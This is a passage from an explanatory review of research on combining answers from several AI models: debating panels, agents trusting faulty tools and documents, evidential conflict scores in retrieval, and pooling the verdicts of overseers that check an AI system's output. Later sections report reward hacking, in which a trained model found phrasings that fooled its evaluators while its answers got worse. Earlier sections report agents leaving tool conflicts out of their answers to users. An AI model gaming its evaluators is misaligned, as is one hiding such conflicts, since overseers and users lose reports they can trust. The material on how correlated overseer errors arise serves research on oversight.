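Choi and colleagues made this comparison on seven benchmarks, with five copies of a model in each group. For Qwen2.5-7B, the vote averaged 76.9% and the best form of discussion 73.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. They also prove that discussion leaves each copy's expected confidence in the right answer unchanged, assuming that a copy only counts how many others gave each answer. The proof explains what happens when models merely follow one another, but it leaves out the arguments, and good arguments are the reason for having a discussion.

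In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate, and compared them with copies that reconsidered the same questions alone. They made some copies answer right after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning of their own. Among the Qwen copies that went on to change their minds in a debate, 65% already gave their new answer at this point, compared with 22% of those that changed their minds alone.

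Debate gained about one percentage point over a vote for two of the three models tested, and less for the third. It also made unanimous wrong answers more common, by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with solitary reflection. After many rounds, the three copies were worth little more than one independent opinion. A slightly better answer thus came with much less reliable agreement, which is a poor bargain if someone downstream treats unanimity as proof. (Overseers that confer before approving an AI's work could fall into false agreement in the same way.)

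Discussion seems to work better when the models differ. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a chat room and asked them to reach a consensus. The models estimated the number of disks in a jar, rated scientific papers, looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work and forecast football matches. In all four tasks, the consensus was more accurate than the average of the three initial answers. For the jars, it reduced the squared error by 16%, and discussion helped more than just seeing the other models' estimates. Groups of three copies of one model, tested on the jars and the papers, gained nothing from discussion.

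*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven judges from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of panels of identical judges fell from 51% to 48%, a change that could be due to chance. In panels without diversity, judges tended to adopt the majority's view whether or not it was right.

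Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a model of when a correct minority can win. An agent that disagrees with the visible majority hides its view with probability c. If it does so, it comes to believe the majority's answer with probability a. If it speaks up, the dissent helps to correct others, at a net rate γ (corrections minus cases where dissent leads someone astray). The correct minority grows if it gains more than it loses:

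(1 − c) × γ > c × a

This holds when c is below γ / (γ + a). For example, with γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the minority can win if agents hide fewer than 55% of their disagreements. If a rises to 0.9, the limit falls to 40%.

They tested this with nine models on tasks where the agents held different clues. To estimate an agent's private view, they asked it separately and told it that nobody would see the answer. The gain from discussion shrank as hiding rose above the limit, and nearly disappeared when every dissenter was forced to conform. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced the hiding. Forcing every agent to speak up helped only one of four models, because the other three already said in public what they said in private. Those three adopted the majority's answer even in private, so telling them to be frank cannot fix the problem.

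### When is a panel worth having?

A panel is useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best, because it reduces the risk of relying on a poor one. On the Colombian questions, the vote was less accurate than the top four models but more accurate than the other 11, and it beat the average model by almost ten points. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that a single model beat the group's consensus in three of their four tasks, but it was Google's model for the jars and the football and Anthropic's for the papers. Google's model was the worst of the three at spotting sabotage. Verga and colleagues favoured panels, while Kohli found them no better than one judge, because Kohli compared the panel with its best member, which can be identified only by someone who knows the correct answers.

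Someone who has a set of correct answers can choose a better panel than the few most accurate models. Li and colleagues started with the top five or seven of their 32 judges and allowed up to two substitutions. In every case they found substitutions that raised the panel's accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and made its errors more varied. The judges they added ranked between 15th and 32nd for accuracy, and those they dropped were among the top six but duplicated each other. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gain on new items would probably be smaller.

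Panels are most valuable when a right answer is easy to recognise. In Chen's test on 63 hard programming problems, the best of 18 models solved 82.5%, but 92.1% had a correct solution from at least one model. A program could reach 92.1% without a vote by running every solution against reliable tests and keeping the ones that worked.

A panel's disagreements may be its most useful output when nobody can check every answer. On Kohli's MNLI items, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when any of the nine judges dissented, so a team that can review only some items should start with those. It should also check a few of the unanimous items, since the judges were wrong on 29 of those 319.

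Testing the models on a sample of questions with checked answers can show whether a panel is worth building. On a mix of fairly easy questions, the best of 15 models in Chen's study was right 92.3% of the time, and all 15 failed on the same 3.3%, so no vote or router could beat the best model by more than 4.4 points. The most successful of the four routers Chen built gained about a tenth of that, too little to distinguish from chance. Another, which used a language model to choose, sent every question to the best model.

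## What do AI agents do when their tools and documents disagree?

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web, running code or handing part of a job to another model. Even a single agent has to combine sources, because what it learned in training may conflict with its documents or the output of its tools. It rarely has a record of how often each source has been right, so it can't weight them by past accuracy.

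Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, had seven models answer the same questions twice, once from memory alone and once using only tools. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted on 14.1% of questions. In those conflicts, the tool-based answer was right 51% of the time, the memory answer 19%, and neither 30%. QwQ, an open reasoning model, gave conflicting answers on 75.4% of questions, and in those conflicts memory was right 44% of the time and the tool-based answer only 7%. Both models are old, and some tool-based answers were probably wrong because the model misused the tool. Still, always choosing the tool-based answer in a conflict would have been more accurate than always choosing memory for GPT-4o, but much less accurate for QwQ.

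### Tools that return wrong answers

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) secretly altered what three tools returned to 14 models to see how agents treat faulty tools. In web search results, they replaced the right answer to a factual question with a plausible wrong one, such as the name of a former German chancellor instead of the current one. Another model supplied summaries of papers and novels, and each summary contained a false claim in place of a true one. A code executor ran the agent's arithmetic but changed the result by a factor of up to two, and sometimes reversed its sign.

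The adoption rate is how often the false content reached the agent's final answer. The override rate counts only questions that the same model answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another model's summaries | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

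More capable models also adopted false answers. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted between 49% and 59% of them. Yang and colleagues also tried inserting answers to unrelated questions, so that the search results gave "11" as the name of the German chancellor, for example. The 14 models still adopted 12.6% of these answers.

The models adopted fewer wrong numbers when the mistake was easy to spot. They adopted 15% of wrong numbers that had the wrong sign but 56% of those with the right sign, and 13% of wrong sums but 57% of wrong logarithms.

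Only 4.2% of final answers that repeated false search or code results contained a warning, and most of those came from one model, Muse Glimmer. Yet the reasoning often contained doubts. When two Qwen models, whose full reasoning is public, adopted a wrong code result, they mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and wrote down the correct number in 73% and 64%. Some of these conflicts were only remarks about rounding or formatting. The final answers thus usually left out the conflict, much as Dempster's rule does when it rescales the masses.

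Yang and colleagues then tried adding instructions to the prompts of six models:

| Added instruction | Adoption, search | Adoption, summaries | Adoption, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare the result with what you know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Tell the user about conflicts | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

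The first instruction also made the models rely less on good tools, and their accuracy with unaltered search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. The verification instruction left accuracy at 94.2%, so it is the better choice overall, but the improvement is small. Labelling search results "low" reliability helped about as much, reducing adoption to 70.3%.

Verification was difficult because new searches returned the same false answer and the executor multiplied every number it printed by the same factor, so repeating a calculation would seem to confirm the error. An agent could have exposed the executor's fault by asking it to compute 2 + 2.

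### Is it a mistake to trust the tool?

An agent that often adopts its tool's answer over its own memory doesn't necessarily have bad judgment. Suppose a search tool is right 95% of the time and memory 55%, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They then conflict on about 48% of questions, and the tool is right in about 90% of those conflicts. An agent that always sided with the tool would do well, but its override rate would be 100%, because that rate counts only cases where memory was right and the tool was wrong. Accepting "11" as a chancellor's name is harder to defend, as is hiding the conflict from the user.

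A fair test of how models handle these conflicts has to include correct tool results as well as incorrect ones. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) first recorded how five small models answered 542 factual questions from memory, then gave them both correct and incorrect tool results. A model with perfect judgment would keep its correct answer whenever the tool was wrong, and follow a correct tool whenever its memory was wrong. The four models trained to follow instructions kept their correct answers in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases where the tool was wrong, and followed the correct tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases where their memory was wrong.

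These models barely distinguished correct tool results from incorrect ones. When Llama 3.1 8B's own answer was wrong, it followed a correct tool 93% of the time and an incorrect one 79% of the time. Further training helped two of the four models without making them reject more correct results. Llama, for example, kept 31.6% of its correct answers after training, up from 17.1%. A third model, Mistral 7B, rose from 10.9% to 53.4% on the same measure, but it followed correct tools only 57.9% of the time, down from 86.0%, so it had mostly learned to distrust tools in general.

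*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) reports even stronger deference. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B had to sort academic papers into 40 categories. It could consult a graph neural network that predicted a paper's category from the citations between papers. The agent's answers matched the network's in 97.6% to 99.2% of cases. In 83% of cases it made only one tool call, though it could also have requested a score that warns of likely errors.

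The instructions told the agent to consult its tools, and deferring was mostly sensible. Among papers whose neighbours in the citation network mostly shared their category, the program was right 71% of the time and the agent alone was right 42% of the time. Agents built on two other models, Mistral and OLMo, were more independent, agreeing with the program only 53% and 60% of the time, but their judgment was worse. They were right on 32% and 36% of papers, while the program was right on 49%.

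Wang and Vemuri measure how much accuracy deference loses by picking, with hindsight, the best of three answers for each paper. That would have raised accuracy in the 71% group to 93%. But one of the three answers came from an agent with a different tool, which listed the categories of neighbouring papers, so the deferring agent couldn't have given it. They also tried to predict which answer to trust from information available at the time, but this didn't improve accuracy overall.

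### Why do some models ignore their tools?

Models seem to do the opposite in mathematics. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied models trained to mix written reasoning with Python code. In 40% to 60% of wrong solutions, the reasoning contradicted the code's output, and in over half of these the model kept to its own reasoning. In at least 15% of all errors, the code had produced the correct result and the model ignored it. In one geometry problem, the code returned the right answer, 17, and the model answered 18.

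Part of the difference comes from looking only at wrong solutions. Suppose the code is right in 80% of conflicts and the reasoning in the other 20%, and a model chooses between them by tossing a coin. It will be wrong in half of the conflicts, and 80% of those errors will come from choosing its own reasoning, even though it has no preference. When tools are usually right, many of a model's errors will be cases of ignoring them. Yang and colleagues made the tools wrong, so their test could only reveal the opposite error, following a tool that is wrong.

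The tools also differ. The code executor runs code the model wrote, so an unexpected result may mean a bug, and a model that has reasoned at length has its own answer to compare with the result. A model asked for a country's capital has less to check a search result against. The instructions matter too, since the prompt for two of the mathematics models called the code's result "only auxiliary" and said they could choose not to believe it.

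Models also seem more likely to accept information from some channels than from others. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, six models adopted 40.2% of the altered numbers when the executor returned them, but 1.8% when the same numbers came in the user's message. The two set-ups differed in other ways, including which tools the agent could use, so the channel may not explain the whole gap.

Xu and colleagues' remedy uses the probability the model gave each piece of its code when writing it. If the geometric mean of these probabilities is at least 0.96, their program inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the result. Otherwise, it tells the model to reconsider its code or its reasoning. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. The remedy can't protect against a faulty executor, because a model can give high probabilities to correct code that the executor then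 runs incorrectly.

### What tools do to confidence

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, asked a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to state its confidence with and without tools. They compared questions that it got wrong in all three of these set-ups:

| Questions | No tool | Prompted to use a tool | Trained to use a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (web search) | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
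| HotpotQA (web search) | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 mathematics (code) | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| MATH-500 mathematics (code) | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers. Code made it less confident in them, but its confidence was still 87%, which is far too high. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to search results being noisy, while running code gives definite feedback. A search usually finds a page that looks relevant even when it doesn't contain the answer, whereas bad code may crash or print something obviously wrong. But they tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the subject may account for some of the difference.

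A model can become more confident in its wrong answers and still be better calibrated overall. Training with search also raised the model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 43.1%. If its confidence on all questions was about the same as on those in the table, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 72 points to 52. On other benchmarks that Xuan and colleagues cite, however, search agents had higher calibration errors than models without tools.

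They then trained agents with a reward that depends on the stated confidence, q, as well as on the answer. With a single weight β for both cases, it is:

reward for a right answer = 1 + β × [1 − (1 − q)²]

reward for a wrong answer = −β × q²

With this version, the agent earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60% and β is 1, stating 60% earns 0.96 on average and stating 95% earns 0.84. The full version allows a different weight for each case. Training of this kind reduced calibration error by up to 68%.

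### The order of the documents

The order in which an agent reads two contradictory documents should make no difference. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested whether it does, using 920 yes/no health questions, each paired with one web page that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. The results are averages across six open models. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

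| Documents | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 15.1 points |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 5.7 points |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% | 45.6 points |
| Correct page, then incorrect page | 82.5% | 8.4 points |
| Incorrect page, then correct page | 71.4% | 16.8 points |

Reversing the order of a correct page and an incorrect one changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of a model's answers. Adding the incorrect page after the correct one lowered average confidence by 5 points and accuracy by 9, while putting it first lowered confidence by 6 points and accuracy by 20. The order affected confidence much less than accuracy, so a user who saw only the confidence would hardly notice the difference. Asking the question with the pages in each order would at least reveal which answers change.

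Han and colleagues also designed a score for deciding which questions a model should answer and which it should leave alone:

score = (1 − α) × confidence − α × risk

Here "risk" is a separate program's estimate of the chance that the model is confidently wrong, and α is 0.5. An answer with 95% confidence and a 60% risk scores 0.175, while one with 80% confidence and a 10% risk scores 0.35, so the model would give the second answer before the first. When the models answered roughly half of the questions, using the score instead of confidence alone raised their accuracy by 20.4 points if they were given only the incorrect page, and by 10.4 points if the incorrect page came first.

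Those gains would be hard to achieve in practice, because Han and colleagues trained a separate risk program for each row of the table. To choose the right one, a user would already have to know that the page was wrong. When given only the incorrect page, the specially trained program ranked a pair of answers correctly 72% of the time. A version that wasn't specific to that situation was correct 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

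The health questions also can't show how well models weigh documents, since the models could answer 82% of them from memory. In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using invented facts about companies. Each question comes with a mix of correct, outdated, false and irrelevant documents. They didn't give the models the documents' dates, although a date is often the best way to recognise an outdated figure.

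### Representing conflict with evidential learning

Two recent systems try to measure conflict explicitly instead of leaving it to the language model. Both are for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches documents and a model answers from them. They use evidential learning, which gives each answer an amount of evidence, e, in place of a probability. With M possible answers:

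mass on an answer = e / S

undecided mass = M / S

S = total evidence + M

If two answers have 1 unit of evidence each, half of the mass is undecided. If they have 100 units each, only 1% is.

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, apply this to each retrieved passage separately. A small model extracts the answer the passage supports, merges different wordings of the same answer, and scores the evidence. A passage with 8 units for answer A and none for B puts 0.8 on A and leaves 0.2 undecided. The system then combines the passages one at a time. It multiplies the masses as Dempster's rule does but moves a share, λ, of the conflict mass to the undecided part:

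new undecided mass = (product of the undecided masses) + λ × K

The rest is divided among the answers in proportion to their compatible products. Setting λ = 1 gives Yager's rule, while Hossain and colleagues use λ = 0.6. If a second passage puts 0.8 on B, then K is 0.64 and the undecided mass is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.42. The system answers directly when the undecided mass is below 0.35, describes the disagreement when it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and declines to answer when it is higher.

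On a set of questions with unreliable or contradictory documents, 34.8% of the new system's responses contained an unsupported claim, compared with 45.3% for the best existing system tested. The new system recognised and explained the disagreement in 51.2% of conflicting cases, compared with 35.2% for the existing one. The two systems were about equally accurate on ordinary questions.

Some of the improvement came from answering less often. The new system declined 39.2% of the difficult questions, and the older one declined 25.1%. Assuming the refusals contained no unsupported claims, such claims appeared in 57% of the new system's remaining responses and 60% of the older one's. With higher thresholds, the new system declined only 28.4% of the questions and made unsupported claims in 32.1% of all responses. On the same assumption, that is 45% of the responses where it didn't decline, a real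 improvement on the older system's 60%.

The combination rule also affected how often responses contained an unsupported claim. In the same system, the rate was 45.6% with Dempster's rule and 35.2% with Yager's rule, which is practically the same as with λ = 0.6. Oddly, the rate was 42.1% with λ = 0, although that setting leaves even less mass undecided than Dempster's rule does.

*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) deals with conflict between a model's memory and its documents. It sorts training questions into four groups, according to whether the model can answer from memory and whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. It then adds two small components to the model. One learns to predict the group from the question alone, and the other from the question and the passages. Adding up the masses for the groups gives each component a mass on "supported" (the passages contain the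 answer), a mass on "unsupported" and an undecided mass.

The conflict score is the K of Dempster's rule:

κ = memory's "supported" × documents' "unsupported" + memory's "unsupported" × documents' "supported"

Suppose the memory component assigns 0.6 to "supported" and 0.1 to "unsupported", and the document component assigns 0.1 and 0.8. Then the conflict score κ is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.49. ERA uses κ to give high-conflict examples more weight while training the model to prefer good answers and to say "I don't know" when neither source has the answer. It reduces the extra weight when the document component's output is uncertain.

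Shin and colleagues measure success with an F1 score that balances answering correctly against abstaining correctly, where 1 is perfect. ERA scored 0.545 with one model and 0.604 with another, compared with 0.465 and 0.524 for the best earlier training method. The first model improved mainly by answering more questions. It abstained on only 41% of the questions it should have declined, down from 48%.

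ERA's κ is computed from two estimates of whether the passages contain the answer, one of which is made without seeing the passages. If the answer in memory is "Paris" and the answer in a passage is "Lyon", the formula doesn't compare the two names. Both estimates also come from the same model and are learned from the same labels, so if both were learned perfectly, κ would always be near zero. ERA may work well for choosing training examples, but κ doesn't measure how much two independent sources contradict each other.

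### What happens when the documents are copies?

Web pages often copy each other, and EvidentialRAG has no way to allow for this. Suppose four pages repeat one report in favour of A, and a single independent page supports B. Each page puts 0.8 on its answer. The system's formulas give:

| Pages, in the order combined | A | B | Undecided | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for A, one for B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | Describes the disagreement |
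| Four copies for A, then one for B | 0.52 | 0.003 | 0.48 | Describes the disagreement |
| One for B, then four copies for A | 0.98 | 0.003 | 0.02 | Answers A |

The first row is correct for all three cases because there are only two independent reports. Counting the copies separately nearly eliminates B, and also hides the conflict if the page for B comes first. The system then answers A with 98% confidence, even though the evidence for A is no stronger than the evidence for B.

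The system is just as limited in assessing reliability. Its evidence score reflects how clearly a passage supports an answer, so a false passage can score as highly as a true one. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all passages as equally reliable, and suggest adding information about each source's credibility and origin.

Discounting pages for low credibility wouldn't solve the copying problem by itself. If we discount each page by half, a single page gives A a belief of 0.4, but four copies still raise it to 0.87. The agent would have to group the copies first and count each group once. It could look for shared mistakes, identical wording or links to the same original report, but it may be hard to tell when separately written pages quote the same press release.

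ERA's document component reads all the passages together instead of counting them one by one, but ERA can still count the same source twice. Shin and colleagues retrieve passages from Wikipedia, which the model was probably trained on. When the model's memory agrees with a retrieved passage, both may come from the same article, so the agreement adds little evidence that the article is right.

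## How should the verdicts of several overseers be combined?

Developers often have overseers, which can be people or models, check an AI system's output before anyone uses it. Each overseer either accepts the output or objects to it. Their verdicts are evidence of how likely the output is to be harmful. Whether to block it also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so it helps to estimate the probability of harm before deciding.

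### Setting the threshold

Suppose that letting a harmful output through (a miss) costs M, and blocking a harmless one (a false alarm) costs F. If the probability of harm is p, letting the output through costs p × M on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × F. Blocking is cheaper when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, we should block an output whenever its probability of being harmful exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. We should then block even an output that is 98% likely to be harmless.

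The right threshold for blocking can change from case to case. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, describes a bank that gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If the bank approves a payment, it earns 2% of the amount if the payment is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent. The bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%. Overseers who answer only "accept" or "block" have already applied their own thresholds, which may be wrong for the case.

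A third option is to send the output to a human. If a review costs R and the reviewer is always right, we should let the output through when p is below R/M, block it when p is above 1 − R/F, and refer it in between. When both mistakes cost 1, this is Chow's rule, which refers everything between R and 1 − R (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). If R is 0.2, for example, a human would see the cases where p is between 20% and 80%. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the probabilities are only estimates. An overconfident overseer will give doubtful cases probabilities outside the middle range, so they never reach the human.

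### Either, both or a human?

Suppose overseer A misses 10% of harmful outputs, overseer B misses 5%, and each objects to 5% of harmless outputs. Suppose also that their errors are independent. If either can block an output, a harmful one gets through only when both miss it, which happens in 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of cases. If both must object to block an output, a harmful one gets through when either misses it, which happens in 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5% of cases.

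At the other extreme, A misses everything that B misses, and the two object to the same harmless outputs. The table compares the rules, assuming for now that the human is always right:

| Rule | Misses (independent errors) | Misses (full overlap) | False alarms (independent errors) | False alarms (full overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Either can block | 0.5% | 5% | 9.75% | 5% |
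| Both must object | 14.5% | 10% | 0.25% | 5% |
| Human settles disagreements | 0.5% | 5% | 0.25% | 5% |

With full overlap, the either rule gives the same results as B alone, so A adds nothing.

The costs determine which rule is best. Suppose 1% of outputs are harmful and the overseers' errors are independent. Bayes' theorem then gives:

| Verdicts | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Both object | 78% |
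| Only B objects | 2.0% |
| Only A objects | 0.95% |
| Both accept | 0.006% |

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 9%, so we should block only when both overseers object. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1% and a single objection is enough. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99%. An objection from B alone meets that threshold but one from A alone does not, so the best rule without a human is to follow B and ignore A.

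A human reviewer can improve on all of these. Suppose the loss is 100 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.25 for a review. Referral is then the best choice when the probability that an output is bad is between 0.25% and 75%. Both kinds of disagreement fall within that range, and cases where the overseers agree fall outside it. Over 10,000 outputs, sending disagreements to the human gives a total loss of about 313, compared with 995 for B alone and 1,015 for the either rule.

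Human reviewers make mistakes, and mistakes are easy to make here because only 14 of the about 955 outputs the reviewer would see, out of 10,000, are harmful. If the reviewer wrongly clears a tenth of the harmful ones, the miss rate rises from 0.5% to 1.9%. The either rule would have blocked all 14.

### How often do overseers miss the same thing?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define false agreement as two overseers both accepting the same false claim. If the claim is "this output is harmless", false agreement is a joint miss. For overseers that accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, with a correlation of ρ between their errors:

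false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap we would expect from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The two error rates also set limits, known as Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ false agreement ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

For overseers A and B, the limits are 0 and 5%. Even a modest correlation makes a large difference:

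| Error correlation | Joint misses | Share of B's misses that A catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims from five datasets. They obtained each model's verdict both by asking it whether the claim was true and by training a probe. A probe is a simple classifier that works from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text.

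The models tended to answer "yes", so on average two models both accepted 30.2% of the false claims. With thresholds raised so that the answers accepted only as many claims as the probes did, this fell to 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes, which look inside the models. Nearly all of the probes' advantage came from greater accuracy rather than greater independence. The overlap expected from independent errors was 9.3% for the answers and 5.4% for the probes, while the extra overlap from correlation was nearly the same (4.0% and 3.7%).

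Pairing models from different families didn't help much. With one type of probe, it lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). This is partly because two of the families each contained a single, less accurate model, which could appear only in mixed pairs. Without those two models, false agreement with the second type of probe was about the same across families as within them. The nine-judge study also found that using different families reduced correlation only slightly.

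Individual pairs varied much more widely, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer choosing a second overseer should therefore measure how often it shares the first one's errors, rather than rely on the two having different makers.

### Finding shared errors without the answers

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing the correct answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect part of it without them. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so an overseer that accepts both must have accepted a false one. If two overseers both accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake, even if nobody knows which claim is false. The share of pairs where this happens is called the consistency floor, because false agreement can't be lower than that.

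Suppose two overseers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, and the floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one overseer rejects the true claim. If both do, each overseer's answers are consistent but backwards, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip.

The consistency floor can't detect shared flips, where the overseers all accept the false claim in a pair and reject the true one, because the same verdicts would have been correct if the other claim had been true. Distinguishing the two situations requires some assumption about which claims are true. Without the answers, the best upper limit on the rate of shared flips is the rate at which the overseers accept a claim together, which is usually far too high to be useful.

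After the adjustment for the models' tendency to say "yes", the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of the false agreement in their answers, depending on the dataset. For probes, it accounted for 5% to 77%. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models' answers typically accepted together were false, while the floor was only 2% to 11%.

A low floor is therefore poor evidence that two overseers rarely share errors. Training an overseer to answer opposite claims consistently would lower the floor towards zero, but might only replace contradictions with flips. The guarantee also fails if someone writes a pair in which both claims are true or both are false. These tests used fixed claims, and the researchers point out that errors may be more correlated when models judge each other's output.

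### When outputs are chosen to score well

The problem gets worse when a developer uses the overseers' scores to pick the highest-scoring of many answers, or to train a model to produce high-scoring answers. Both methods favour answers that the overseers overrate. When this raises the score without improving the answers, researchers call it reward hacking.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate errors that all the evaluators share from errors peculiar to each one. Averaging shrinks only the second kind, as it did with the altimeters whose errors were correlated. If the two kinds are unrelated, and the errors peculiar to each of J evaluators have the same variance (the "own variance"), the expected disagreement is:

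expected variance among the scores = own variance × (J − 1) / J

The formula doesn't contain the variance of the shared errors, so the amount of disagreement can't show how large the shared error is. Afrin and Shihab prove that no other analysis of the scores can either. If every evaluator overrates an answer by one point, the scores are the same as if the answer were one point better.

Choosing the highest-scoring answer tends to select one that is overrated, as a simple model shows. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and so do each evaluator's errors, with a correlation of 0.3 between evaluators. We generate 32 answers and keep the one with the highest score. On average, a single evaluator overrates the winner by 1.46, the mean of five evaluators by 0.76, and the mean of an unlimited number by 0.54. With 1,000 answers instead of 32, even the mean of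 an unlimited number of evaluators overrates the winner by 0.85. Afrin and Shihab prove that if errors are no more prone to extremes than a bell curve, the expected overrating from selection is at most √(2v × ln K), where K is the number of answers and v is the error variance of the mean score.

Training can exploit a shared error much more strongly. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) analyse a standard form of training that rewards high scores and penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. At its theoretical optimum, this training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If all the evaluators overrate one of two equally good answers by 1 point, training multiplies the odds of the model choosing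 the overrated answer over the other by about 7 when λ is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

They also prove that, as the number of evaluators n grows, the trained model approaches the one that training on the evaluators' long-run average score would produce. If that average is right, the remaining error shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√n. If it is wrong, adding evaluators only makes the model settle more reliably on the wrong behaviour.

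Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small model on school mathematics problems, using the average verdict of four different models as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The model had found ways of writing that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong. In an earlier run with a single evaluator, it did this with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

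With a single evaluator, including the correct answer in the evaluation of just 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse. That agrees with Afrin and Shihab's proof, because the correct answers are information from outside the scores. But this remedy is harder to apply where nobody is certain of the correct answers. When Afrin and Shihab used two other models as the standard of quality, the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

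### Mean, minimum or a penalty for disagreement?

Instead of averaging the scores, a developer can use the lowest one, or subtract a penalty that grows with the variance among them. The table compares these rules for three answers, using a penalty of half the variance:

| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Bad, but fools one evaluator | 10, 7, 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
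| Bad, but fools all three | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The minimum and the penalty both reject the second answer, which the mean would rank above the decent one. All three rules select the third answer. The cautious rules can also reject an excellent answer if only one evaluator recognises that it is excellent.

In an early study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five evaluators that differed only in their random starting points, with a larger model standing in for human preferences. They generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, selecting by the mean score made the chosen answers worse once there were enough to choose from. Selecting by the minimum, or by the mean minus a penalty for variance, did not. When they instead trained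 a model on the scores, both of these methods reduced the decline, but preventing it completely also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

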